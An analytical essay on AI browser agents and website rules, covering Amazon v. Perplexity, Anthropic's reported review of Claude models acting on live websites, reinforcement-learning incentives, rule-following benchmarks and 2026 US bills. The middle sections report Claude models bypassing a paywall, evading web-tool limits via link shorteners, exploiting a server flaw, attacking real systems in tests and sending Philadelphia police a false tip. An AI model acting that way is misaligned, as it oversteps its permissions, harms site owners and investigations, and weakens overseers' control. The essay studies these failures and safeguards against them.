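A contract claim against Perplexity would be harder. The company managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024, but Comet works through customers' accounts. The *Bright Data* ruling shows that a site's terms don't necessarily cover a company's other activities just because it has held an account. Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of causing customers to break their contracts or of interfering with Amazon's computers (trespass to chattels). Wilson Sonsini also mentions the copyright law against circumvention, but Amazon would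 have to show that Perplexity bypassed the login, and customers had logged in themselves.

An older case, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), suggests that such claims can succeed. The facts are murky, but as Goldman interprets them, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software that bought scarce tickets and helped the brokers avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, even though the brokers operated the software.

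The Ninth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters. Appeals courts elsewhere can disagree, and none had ruled on the question before. The decision concerns only Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, so it isn't a final verdict even between these two companies.

Amazon now disputes that evidence. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proves that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's, or control the assistant more closely than the panel believed, the main reason for the August ruling would no longer apply.

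Amazon has blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store. The August ruling doesn't prevent this. The panel found that Perplexity had probably not broken two anti-hacking laws, but it didn't order Amazon to let any agent in.

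## What agents do when they meet a restriction

The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's assistant as the customer's tool, but an AI model, not the customer, chooses each click. A provider's policy on websites' rules therefore has little effect if the model doesn't follow those rules.

Suppose a guest asks an assistant to book a room at the hotel if it costs less than £150. The hotel has published its rule that agents must get the guest's confirmation before paying. The agent could break the rule in three ways:

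- **It never reads the rule.** It goes from a search result to the booking form without opening the file or page that contains the rule.
- **It reads the rule and misapplies it.** It decides that the guest's original request already counts as confirmation.
- **It reads the rule and overrides it.** It recognises that it needs confirmation, gets no answer from the guest, and pays anyway because only one room is left.

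The hotel's log would show a submitted payment form each time, so measurements of web traffic can't distinguish the failures. Telling them apart requires the transcript, which records what the model received, wrote and did, and normally only the provider has it.

### Anthropic's review of its own transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes some of what Anthropic found in its transcripts, including Claude models doing things on real websites that nobody had intended. Many of the cases come from evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities and behaviour.

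Anthropic began its review in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the company started with cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a test system and is supposed to have no internet access. In some of these, a configuration error had let Claude reach the internet and enter three organisations' systems, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the findings. Anthropic then checked tests that use the live web on purpose. It found nothing as serious, so it widened the search to milder cases. The review is still going on.

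Anthropic sorts the milder cases into four categories. The examples and settings below come from Park's summary.

| What the model did | Example | Where Anthropic saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server | Used a university's server for a scientific analysis after running into an error | Web-search and science tests |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Sent the police an invented tip | Tests of computer use, and internal use |
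| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Took data from a local government's map site | A test of difficult questions, and internal use |
| Got around limits in its own web tool | Used outside link-shortening services | Internal use |

Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

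Rijo points out that Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs that went wrong. The cases therefore show that Claude models do these things, but not how often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of completions (individual outputs).

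That rate is reassuring about Claude's work in general, but the hotel would want to know how often Claude circumvents a restriction when it meets one. Most completions never involve a restriction. If one in a thousand did, 0.01 percent of all completions would be 10 percent of the ones that did.

### Misapplying or overriding

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Some of this may be misreading the restriction rather than overriding it, because a model that fails to get a page one way may take the failure for a technical fault and try another way.

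While working on an internal statistics project, Claude obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally provides for a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesperson as saying that nobody had asked the model to do this. The data consisted of totals, and Anthropic says Claude didn't touch the voter registration system or any individual's records. This appears to be one of the cases in the October report, where Anthropic mentions a state agency's fee without naming the state.

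A fee clearly signals that the owner wants payment, so Claude probably overrode the restriction. However, the agency's website had a loophole and granted access when the model requested it, which the model could have treated as permission. Only the transcript would show whether the model had information about the fee, and Anthropic has withheld many details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

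The clearest evidence of agents overriding restrictions comes from the earlier cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic altered a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger evidence that its surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic thinks this behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and booking a hotel is very different from such a test.

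The models used link-shortening services to avoid a limit in Anthropic's own tool, so no permission signal on a website could have prevented this.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police ask for information about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the tip form for a real case.

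In its message to the police, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked them to get in touch if this was relevant, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The page contained no description of a suspect. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model left the name and contact fields blank, so the police couldn't have replied.

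Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in or open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or submit anything "destructive". It had not ruled out submitting forms. The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered a false witness statement, which can mislead a murder investigation, but the model seems not to have recognised that it applied. This is best understood as misapplying Anthropic's rule, not one set by the website. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the page had a notice about automated visitors.

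The test's design was also at fault. Anthropic let a model practise on other people's live websites, where it could submit forms, and relied on the word "destructive" to keep it from doing harm. A person hired to test forms would know not to send the police an invented sighting, but a developer can't safely assume the same of a model.

The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes a statement in which the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

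According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later. During those eleven weeks, the spam filter, which had no connection with AI permissions, did more to protect the investigation than anything Anthropic had in place.

Fortune mentions another case, closer to the hotel's payment rule, in which a Claude model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. This wording suggests that the model's instructions told it to stop there. If so, it failed at the point where the hotel wants an agent to pause. Fortune's account doesn't make clear whether the model forgot, misunderstood or ignored the instruction.

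### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. InternetUA's *Втручання у держресурси США* (2026) reports that the company has also stopped some public tests or moved them offline, restricted the models' web tools, and built new systems to detect and block these actions. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tooling blocked every case in the report. This check was necessary but easy to pass, because Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested them.

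Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier change with a narrower purpose. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, checks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

A similar check could stop an agent from getting around the hotel's login page. It would be less useful against an ordinary-looking form submission, because the same click may be allowed on one website and forbidden on another. The software would have to know the site's rules, as it would if it enforced agent-permissions.json in the browser.

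Anthropic is also modifying its training. Park reports that the company thinks test instructions that spelled out the targets, allowed actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. That is probably true of the police form. But Anthropic accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day, and a guest who asks for a room by the harbour won't specify network boundaries.

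### Why training can turn a refusal into an obstacle

Models learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Suppose a training task is to find the price of a hotel's double room, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, but the hotel's server refuses the request. A model that stops and reports the refusal gets 0, while one that tries a workaround with a one-in-five chance of success gets 0.2 on average, so training strengthens the tendency to try the workaround.

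A penalty can discourage workarounds only if the developer catches enough of them. If the model gains 1 point when a workaround succeeds and loses 1 point when it is caught, the average reward for trying is the chance of success minus the chance of being caught. At a 20 percent chance of success, the developer has to catch more than 20 percent of attempts to make stopping the better choice. If a more capable model succeeds 80 percent of the time, the developer has to catch more than 80 percent or set a larger penalty.

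Developers could instead reward the model for stopping, but not every failed request is a refusal. The hotel's calendar might time out because the server is busy, and the assistant should then try again or look for a phone number on another page. A model rewarded whenever it stops may quit helping the guest at the first error. It has to learn to tell a broken page from one it isn't allowed to use, which is difficult because websites often return an error code with no explanation.

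According to Park's summary, Anthropic attributes this behaviour to imperfect training tasks, which sometimes reward a model for finding loopholes or evading limits. The model may then try the same approach elsewhere. Anthropic filters out such rewards when it finds them. This explanation fits the four categories well, since all of them involve a model trying to finish an ordinary task, but Anthropic doesn't publish an experiment that traces any of these cases to a particular part of training.

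Many tests give models an incentive to get around restrictions. A web-search test that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a model that reached it by avoiding a fee. Because models vary from run to run, Anthropic runs each task hundreds or thousands of times. This helps catch rare misbehaviour, but it also means that a rare workaround may happen several times on a live website.

### Benchmarks that score rule-following

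*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) changes the scoring. It has 375 tasks of the kind office workers do in business software, and 3,057 policies for the agent to follow as it does them. An agent gets credit under its main measure, Completion under Policy (CuP), only if it finishes the task without breaking any policy that applies:

CuP = tasks completed with no violations ÷ all tasks

The best of three agents completed 34 percent of the tasks. The agents broke a rule in more than a third of the tasks they completed, and an ordinary benchmark would have counted those tasks as successes. If that share held for the best agent, its CuP, the percentage of tasks completed without breaking a rule, was below 23 percent.

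The agents could have ignored far fewer than a third of the rules, because each task has about eight policies. If an agent followed each policy 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all eight in about 66 percent of tasks. Agents that usually follow any single rule can therefore still commit frequent violations on a website with several. Real violations tend to cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

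About 70 percent of the violations concerned user consent or strict execution. Strict execution roughly means doing what the task requires without adding steps or inventing details. In the hotel case, paying without confirmation would violate consent, and the Philadelphia tip would violate strict execution.

All three agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the completion rate is badly out of date. The seven browser agents that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 finished every task on their site. The gap between completion and compliance could have narrowed since GPT-4o, because newer models follow instructions better, or widened, because they are better at finding ways around obstacles.

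ScrapeBench suggests that whether an agent obeys a restriction depends heavily on the model. Some models obeyed bans on scraping most of the time, and one hardly ever did. The bans were in the models' prompts, so the violations came from misapplying or overriding them. The same is true of ST-WebAgentBench, which gives agents its policies with the task. An agent on the open web has to find the rules first, so it could comply less often.

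ChatGPT-User found and obeyed robots.txt in Cloudflare's 2025 test, but the software around a model can do both without the model reading the file. The test therefore provides little evidence about how a browser agent would respond to a rule it came across halfway through a booking.

A fuller test could measure the three failures separately. Researchers could build a copy of the hotel's website and give an agent the same booking task 200 times, half with the payment rule in a file on the site and half with the rule in the agent's prompt. In the runs with the rule in the prompt, they would also ask the agent, just before payment, whether the rule allowed it to pay.

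Suppose the agent pays without confirmation 80 times in the first set and 30 times in the second. The difference of 50 would be a fair estimate of how often it failed because it never read the rule. If it had correctly answered that payment was forbidden in 10 of those 30 runs, those 10 would be overrides and the remaining 20 would be misapplications. The question might make the agent more careful, so the number of overrides could be too low.

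## Should providers make their agents comply?

A provider could make sure its agents don't miss a website's rules by having its software look for them before an agent does anything on the site. The software could also block forbidden actions, so that the model couldn't override the rules. Many publishers want AI companies to do more of this. Perplexity, EFF and some browser developers reply that people should be free to choose the software they use on the web, and that a website has no more right to veto an AI agent than to veto a browser.

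### The case for enforcement

A large provider can affect more agents with a single change than any website could. On 28 January 2026, Google launched auto browse, which lets its Gemini model click and type in Chrome. Only paying subscribers in the US could use it at first, but No Hacks, a website about web development, puts Chrome's user base at 3 billion. If Google's software held back every payment that needed confirmation, it would protect every hotel that published a confirmation rule. Otherwise, each hotel has to detect agents that look just like its guests.

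Supporters also argue that website owners bear the costs when bots ignore rules. The Office of Rep. Foushee (2026), who sponsors a federal bill against disguised bots, cites security risks and infrastructure costs. The News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, says local news sites are "overwhelmed by millions of bot hits each day". These complaints are mainly about scraping. A booking agent makes far fewer requests and may bring the hotel £140, so the hotel's main cost would come from mistakes. For example, if a guest who never meant to book disputes the charge, the room may stay empty.

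Signals also lose their value if the largest agents ignore them. TollBit's *Two governments, one message* (2026) calls robots.txt a handshake, which needs two willing parties. PPC Land reports that guidance from IAB Australia, an advertising industry body, already concludes that the file is not a reliable control for live agents. A site owner who accepts that conclusion has good reason to stop writing rules and instead block every agent, including those that would follow the rules.

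### The case for loyalty to the user

Perplexity publicly argued the opposite after Amazon told it to remove Comet's assistant from Amazon's store. It accused Amazon of trying to stop people "shopping with their own AI assistants" and of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Perplexity gains if Comet can shop anywhere, but the argument is older than Comet, and some people who design the web support it.

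*Web User Agents* (2026), a draft by the Technical Architecture Group of the standards body W3C, uses "user agent" for any software that deals with websites on a person's behalf, including browsers and AI systems that act for a user. Under the draft, such software has a duty of loyalty, which means putting its user's interests above those of its maker and everyone else. Neither W3C nor its members have endorsed the draft.

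Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla developer, argues that this matters beyond AI. People can change a page's fonts, block its trackers or use assistive technology without asking the site. If Amazon's terms could forbid AI agents, another site's terms could forbid ad blockers, and that site could sue the maker of a browser with one built in. On this view, the guest, not the hotel, decides whether an agent should ask before paying.

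EFF's objection concerns access to public information. Noble argues that the IETF's work on AI preferences and signed requests would give website owners "veto power over a wide range of important uses", and that sites could use signatures to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. She also warns that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries. Kahle (2025), the founder of the Internet Archive, had raised the same issue a year earlier in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, on an IETF mailing list.

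Noble criticises technical standards for crawling, not rules about payment, but her objection also applies to voluntary enforcement. If the largest providers obeyed every signal, most people would face the same veto without any change in the law.

The comparison with browsers supports Perplexity less than it first appears to. Nottingham, a co-author of *HTTP Semantics*, argues in *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story* (2026) that a browser represents websites' interests as well as its user's. Browser makers and websites negotiate how to balance those interests openly in standards bodies, so a site knows roughly what a browser will do with a page. AI agents have no such agreed role, and a site can't tell whether an agent will discard what it reads, store it or republish it.

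The W3C draft also allows user agents to have obligations to websites. A user agent may help its user make "a credible commitment to a page" in return for a service, and keeping that commitment isn't disloyal to the user. A guest's agent could therefore promise to get confirmation in exchange for using the hotel's booking form.

### Whether scale changes what a user may delegate

Marro and colleagues point out that automation often causes harm through its scale, not through anyone's intent. One automated form submission may be harmless, but hundreds per second can overwhelm a server. A guest who asks an AI agent to check a hotel's calendar may therefore create a problem that checking it in person or asking a friend would not, even though the requests seem alike.

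Suppose 200 people want a room near the harbour, and each checks five hotels by hand before booking one. The hotels get 1,000 visits and 200 bookings. If each person's agent checks 50 hotels instead, the hotels get 10,000 visits and the same 200 bookings, even though no guest has done anything wrong.

This is a good argument for limiting load, but it doesn't give the hotel a right to choose the guest's software. Providers are well placed to apply such a limit because they can count searches across all their users, whereas under agent-permissions.json each agent counts only its own searches.

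Scale also matters to the payment rule because a flaw in a popular model can repeat the same booking mistake at thousands of hotels, while a careless person makes it once. If a provider's agents made a million bookings and misread the price in 1 percent of them, 10,000 guests would get the wrong bill. A confirmation step would give each guest a chance to catch the error.

### Small sites and large platforms

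Signals might protect small websites or help large platforms keep out competitors. Amazon was introducing its own shopping agent, Buy for Me, when it objected to Comet, according to Futurism. If every provider had to enforce any signal it found, Amazon could exclude rival agents with one line in a file while still allowing its own.

Unlike Amazon, the hotel has no agent of its own, can't afford to turn guests away, and has no engineers to detect agents that break its rules. If providers made their agents comply, the hotel would get some of the protection that Amazon can build for itself.

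A rule's content matters more here than the size of the site. "Ask the guest before paying" applies equally to every agent and lets guests choose which one to use, while "No agents except ours" favors the site's own agent and removes that choice. A provider could make its agents follow the first kind of rule and ignore the second, but it would then have to judge which rules are fair. That would be awkward for a company such as Google, which runs its own hotel search.

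### Accessibility, research and journalism

Noble thinks a website veto would endanger accessibility tools, among other uses. A guest who can't operate the hotel's calendar with a mouse may depend on an agent to book a room. A rule against all agents would shut that guest out, even if the owner only meant to stop scrapers. The payment rule wouldn't, as long as the guest can confirm through the assistant, for example by voice. A provider could exempt disabled people from rules against agents, but it would have to ask users about their disabilities. Letting everyone use an agent to read pages and fill in forms would avoid the need to ask.

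Enforcement could also make access easier. Marro and colleagues observe that blanket blocking already harms accessibility tools. With their file, a site could let an accessibility auditor open menus and check form fields but not submit anything. Disabled users would benefit if owners replaced their blocks with rules like this. However, owners could also add rules and keep the blocks.

Research and journalism are harder to accommodate because the owner of the site under investigation sets the rules. A hotel chain that quoted higher prices to some guests could forbid agents from comparing prices under different profiles. People who run their own agents could still ignore the rule, as Marro and colleagues expect some researchers to do, but a reporter who has only a commercial assistant could not if its provider made it comply.

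The payment rule threatens such work much less. A reporter looking for hidden charges may need to reach the payment page, but hardly ever needs an agent to pay unattended.

### Who answers for a mistaken booking

Educated Guesswork argues that users should be responsible for what their software does, because they choose it, configure it and decide which sites to visit. Websites would rather hold the vendor responsible, so they don't have to pursue their own customers one by one. The Ninth Circuit's view that the customer is the one accessing Amazon fits this argument. But the post concedes that a vendor could send the browser instructions unrelated to the user's request.

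The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The user gave a vague instruction, the provider built the agent that interpreted it, and the hotel took the money in good faith.

Confirmation makes it easier to assign responsibility. A guest who saw the £140 price and the cancellation terms and pressed a button to confirm can fairly be expected to pay. If the agent paid without asking, the provider was best placed to prevent the mistake and should usually cover the loss. A provider that wants courts to treat its agent as the user's tool therefore has its own reason to enforce the payment rule.

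### Obeying rules on actions but not on reading

As a compromise, providers could enforce a website's rules on actions and server load but let users decide how to read public pages. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) suggested that user-directed agents might need norms separate from the robots.txt specification. The Internet Archive (2026), writing about crawlers, also wants to target the harm: "The problem isn't anonymous bots. The problem is excessive, harmful scraping."

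The table applies the compromise, and the two positions it falls between, to rules the hotel might publish.

| Rule | Enforce every signal | Follow the user | Enforce rules on actions and load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the guest before paying | The agent must ask | The agent asks unless the guest has told it not to | The agent must ask |
| No more than 20 calendar searches an hour | The agent stops at 20 | The agent continues if the guest needs more | The agent stops at 20 |
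| Don't summarise the room descriptions | The agent gives no summary | The agent summarises them | The agent summarises them |
| No agents anywhere on the site | The agent leaves | The agent books the room | The agent reads the pages, and the guest books by hand |

As the last row shows, the compromise would still let Amazon use a ban on actions to keep out rival shopping agents. Providers would therefore need an exception for rules that exclude agents altogether instead of setting conditions on what they do.

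The compromise also does little for publishers, because an assistant can summarise the articles they sell without clicking anything or straining the server. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Laurel Lee, Condé Nast's Roger Lynch complains that AI companies use publishers' work to build systems that "directly compete with us". Publishers therefore need either payment or the usage rules that AIPREF is still debating.

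The compromise works well for the hotel, because its third and fourth wishes concern actions and it benefits when an assistant describes its rooms accurately to a guest. The hotel also objects to training. A guest who asks for a room hasn't asked the provider to train on the hotel's photographs, so the argument from loyalty gives the provider no reason to ignore that objection.

### How enforcement could work

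A provider that accepted a duty to enforce the hotel's rules would need to build several things into its software:

1. **Reading the signal.** The software looks for the site's rules before the agent's first action and checks again before a payment, in case the payment page has its own version.
2. **A default for silence.** If the site has published nothing, the software lets the agent read pages and fill in forms, but asks the user before any payment.
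3. **An override.** The user can set aside some rules, such as a ban on summaries. The provider decides in advance which rules the user can't set aside.
4. **A record.** The software stores the rule it found, the price and terms it showed the guest, and the time of the guest's answer.

AI Productivity reports that most popular domains have published no rules for agents, so the default for sites without rules would matter more often than the rules. Treating a lack of rules as refusal would bar agents from most of the web, including sites whose owners would welcome them, but treating it as permission for everything would let an agent spend money simply because a site had published none.

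The limit on overrides would inconvenience the hotel's guests very little. If the provider refuses to let the agent pay unattended, a guest who is tired of confirming can still press the button. The same limit would burden guests much more if it applied to a ban on agents, because a guest who depends on an agent may have no other way to book.

An outside auditor could test the system on copies of booking sites. A standard rule of thumb is that if none of *n* independent trials contains a violation, the true rate is below 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. An auditor who saw no unconfirmed payment in 300 test bookings could conclude that such payments probably occur in fewer than 1 percent of similar bookings. Showing a rate below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 bookings. Real websites vary more than test copies, so the auditor should also check a sample of the provider's records. The records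 show where people travel and what they spend, so the provider should remove names before the auditor sees them and delete the records after a set time.

### Safeguards providers already have

Providers of browser agents already restrict some actions, mainly to protect their users. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the agent would ask before consequential actions such as purchases and would refuse some high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers. Anthropic said in August 2025 that Claude for Chrome would ask before making purchases, publishing or sharing personal data, and that it would be blocked from whole categories of sites, including financial services and adult content. In December 2025 Google said that its agent in Chrome would ask before completing purchases and before visiting sensitive sites such as banks. The companies may have changed these details since the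 announcements.

These agents may therefore include the hotel's confirmation step even if the hotel publishes no rule. Providers can also check a site's address and hold back an action, as the safeguards show, so they wouldn't need a new kind of control to enforce the hotel's payment rule.

But the provider chooses these safeguards and can relax them if users find the questions annoying. Enforcing the hotel's rule would be convenient for the guest, but it would also be a commitment to the hotel, and the provider couldn't drop it just because users preferred fewer interruptions.

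### The bills of 2026

None of the three main US bills on agents' access to websites would require an agent to obey a permission signal. Two would require agents to identify themselves, and the third would require large platforms to admit agents. In *Web Scraping Digest*, Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) see a focus on transparency in recent legislation, and the identification requirements fit that description.

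The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a "stealth bot" as one that accesses a site without disclosing its identity and purpose. The 17 July draft would ban using such a bot in a way likely to burden a site's technical or commercial operation, and would separately ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could seek up to $53,000 per violation, and states could also sue. Representative Laurel Lee introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill*, reported that publishers had gone to Washington to lobby for it.

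The draft defines bots very broadly, including any "client" or "user agent" that accesses a website. Educated Guesswork notes that Vivaldi, an ordinary browser, mostly sends Chrome's user-agent string because many sites mistreat browsers they don't recognise. Read literally, the definition could make Vivaldi a stealth bot, although its maker would break the law only if one of the two bans also applied. "Commercial operation" is also open-ended, and a site might argue that an agent burdens it by skipping adverts.

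An agent could comply with this bill and still break the hotel's payment rule if it gave its name and purpose, then paid without the guest's confirmation. Disclosure would help the hotel identify the provider afterwards or refuse the agent next time, and it would also make it easier for Amazon to refuse Comet.

The New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) covers AI agents too, but only when they visit news sites, so it wouldn't help the hotel. An agent would have to name its product, version and company in its user-agent string, and disclose every purpose for which the content could be used. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day, and publishers could obtain subpoenas to identify suspected violators.

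EFF and other civil society groups object that publishers could unmask people without first showing any misconduct. *Letter of Opposition to NY S.9934A/A.11292* (2026), from the technology trade group NetChoice, objects that the bill would also cover search indexing and security scanning and doesn't require a violator to have known about the violation. The legislature passed the bill in June. Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul would not act on it before the November election, and she doesn't appear to have signed or vetoed it since.

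Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July, takes nearly the opposite approach. As Davis Wright Tremaine explains, large platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user" and could not simply exclude outside agents or favour their own. Providers would have to register with the FTC, keep auditable records and follow their users' instructions with the care of a prudent person. Agents would enter through a separate interface, where platforms could set security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access. The bill doesn't address agents such as Comet's, which work through the user's own browser.

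Warner's bill targets major platforms, so a twenty-room hotel would probably fall outside it. The provider's duty of care might still lead it to confirm an expensive booking, but it would owe that duty to the guest, not the hotel. If the agent paid without authorisation, the bill would leave open whether the guest, the hotel or the provider should bear the loss.
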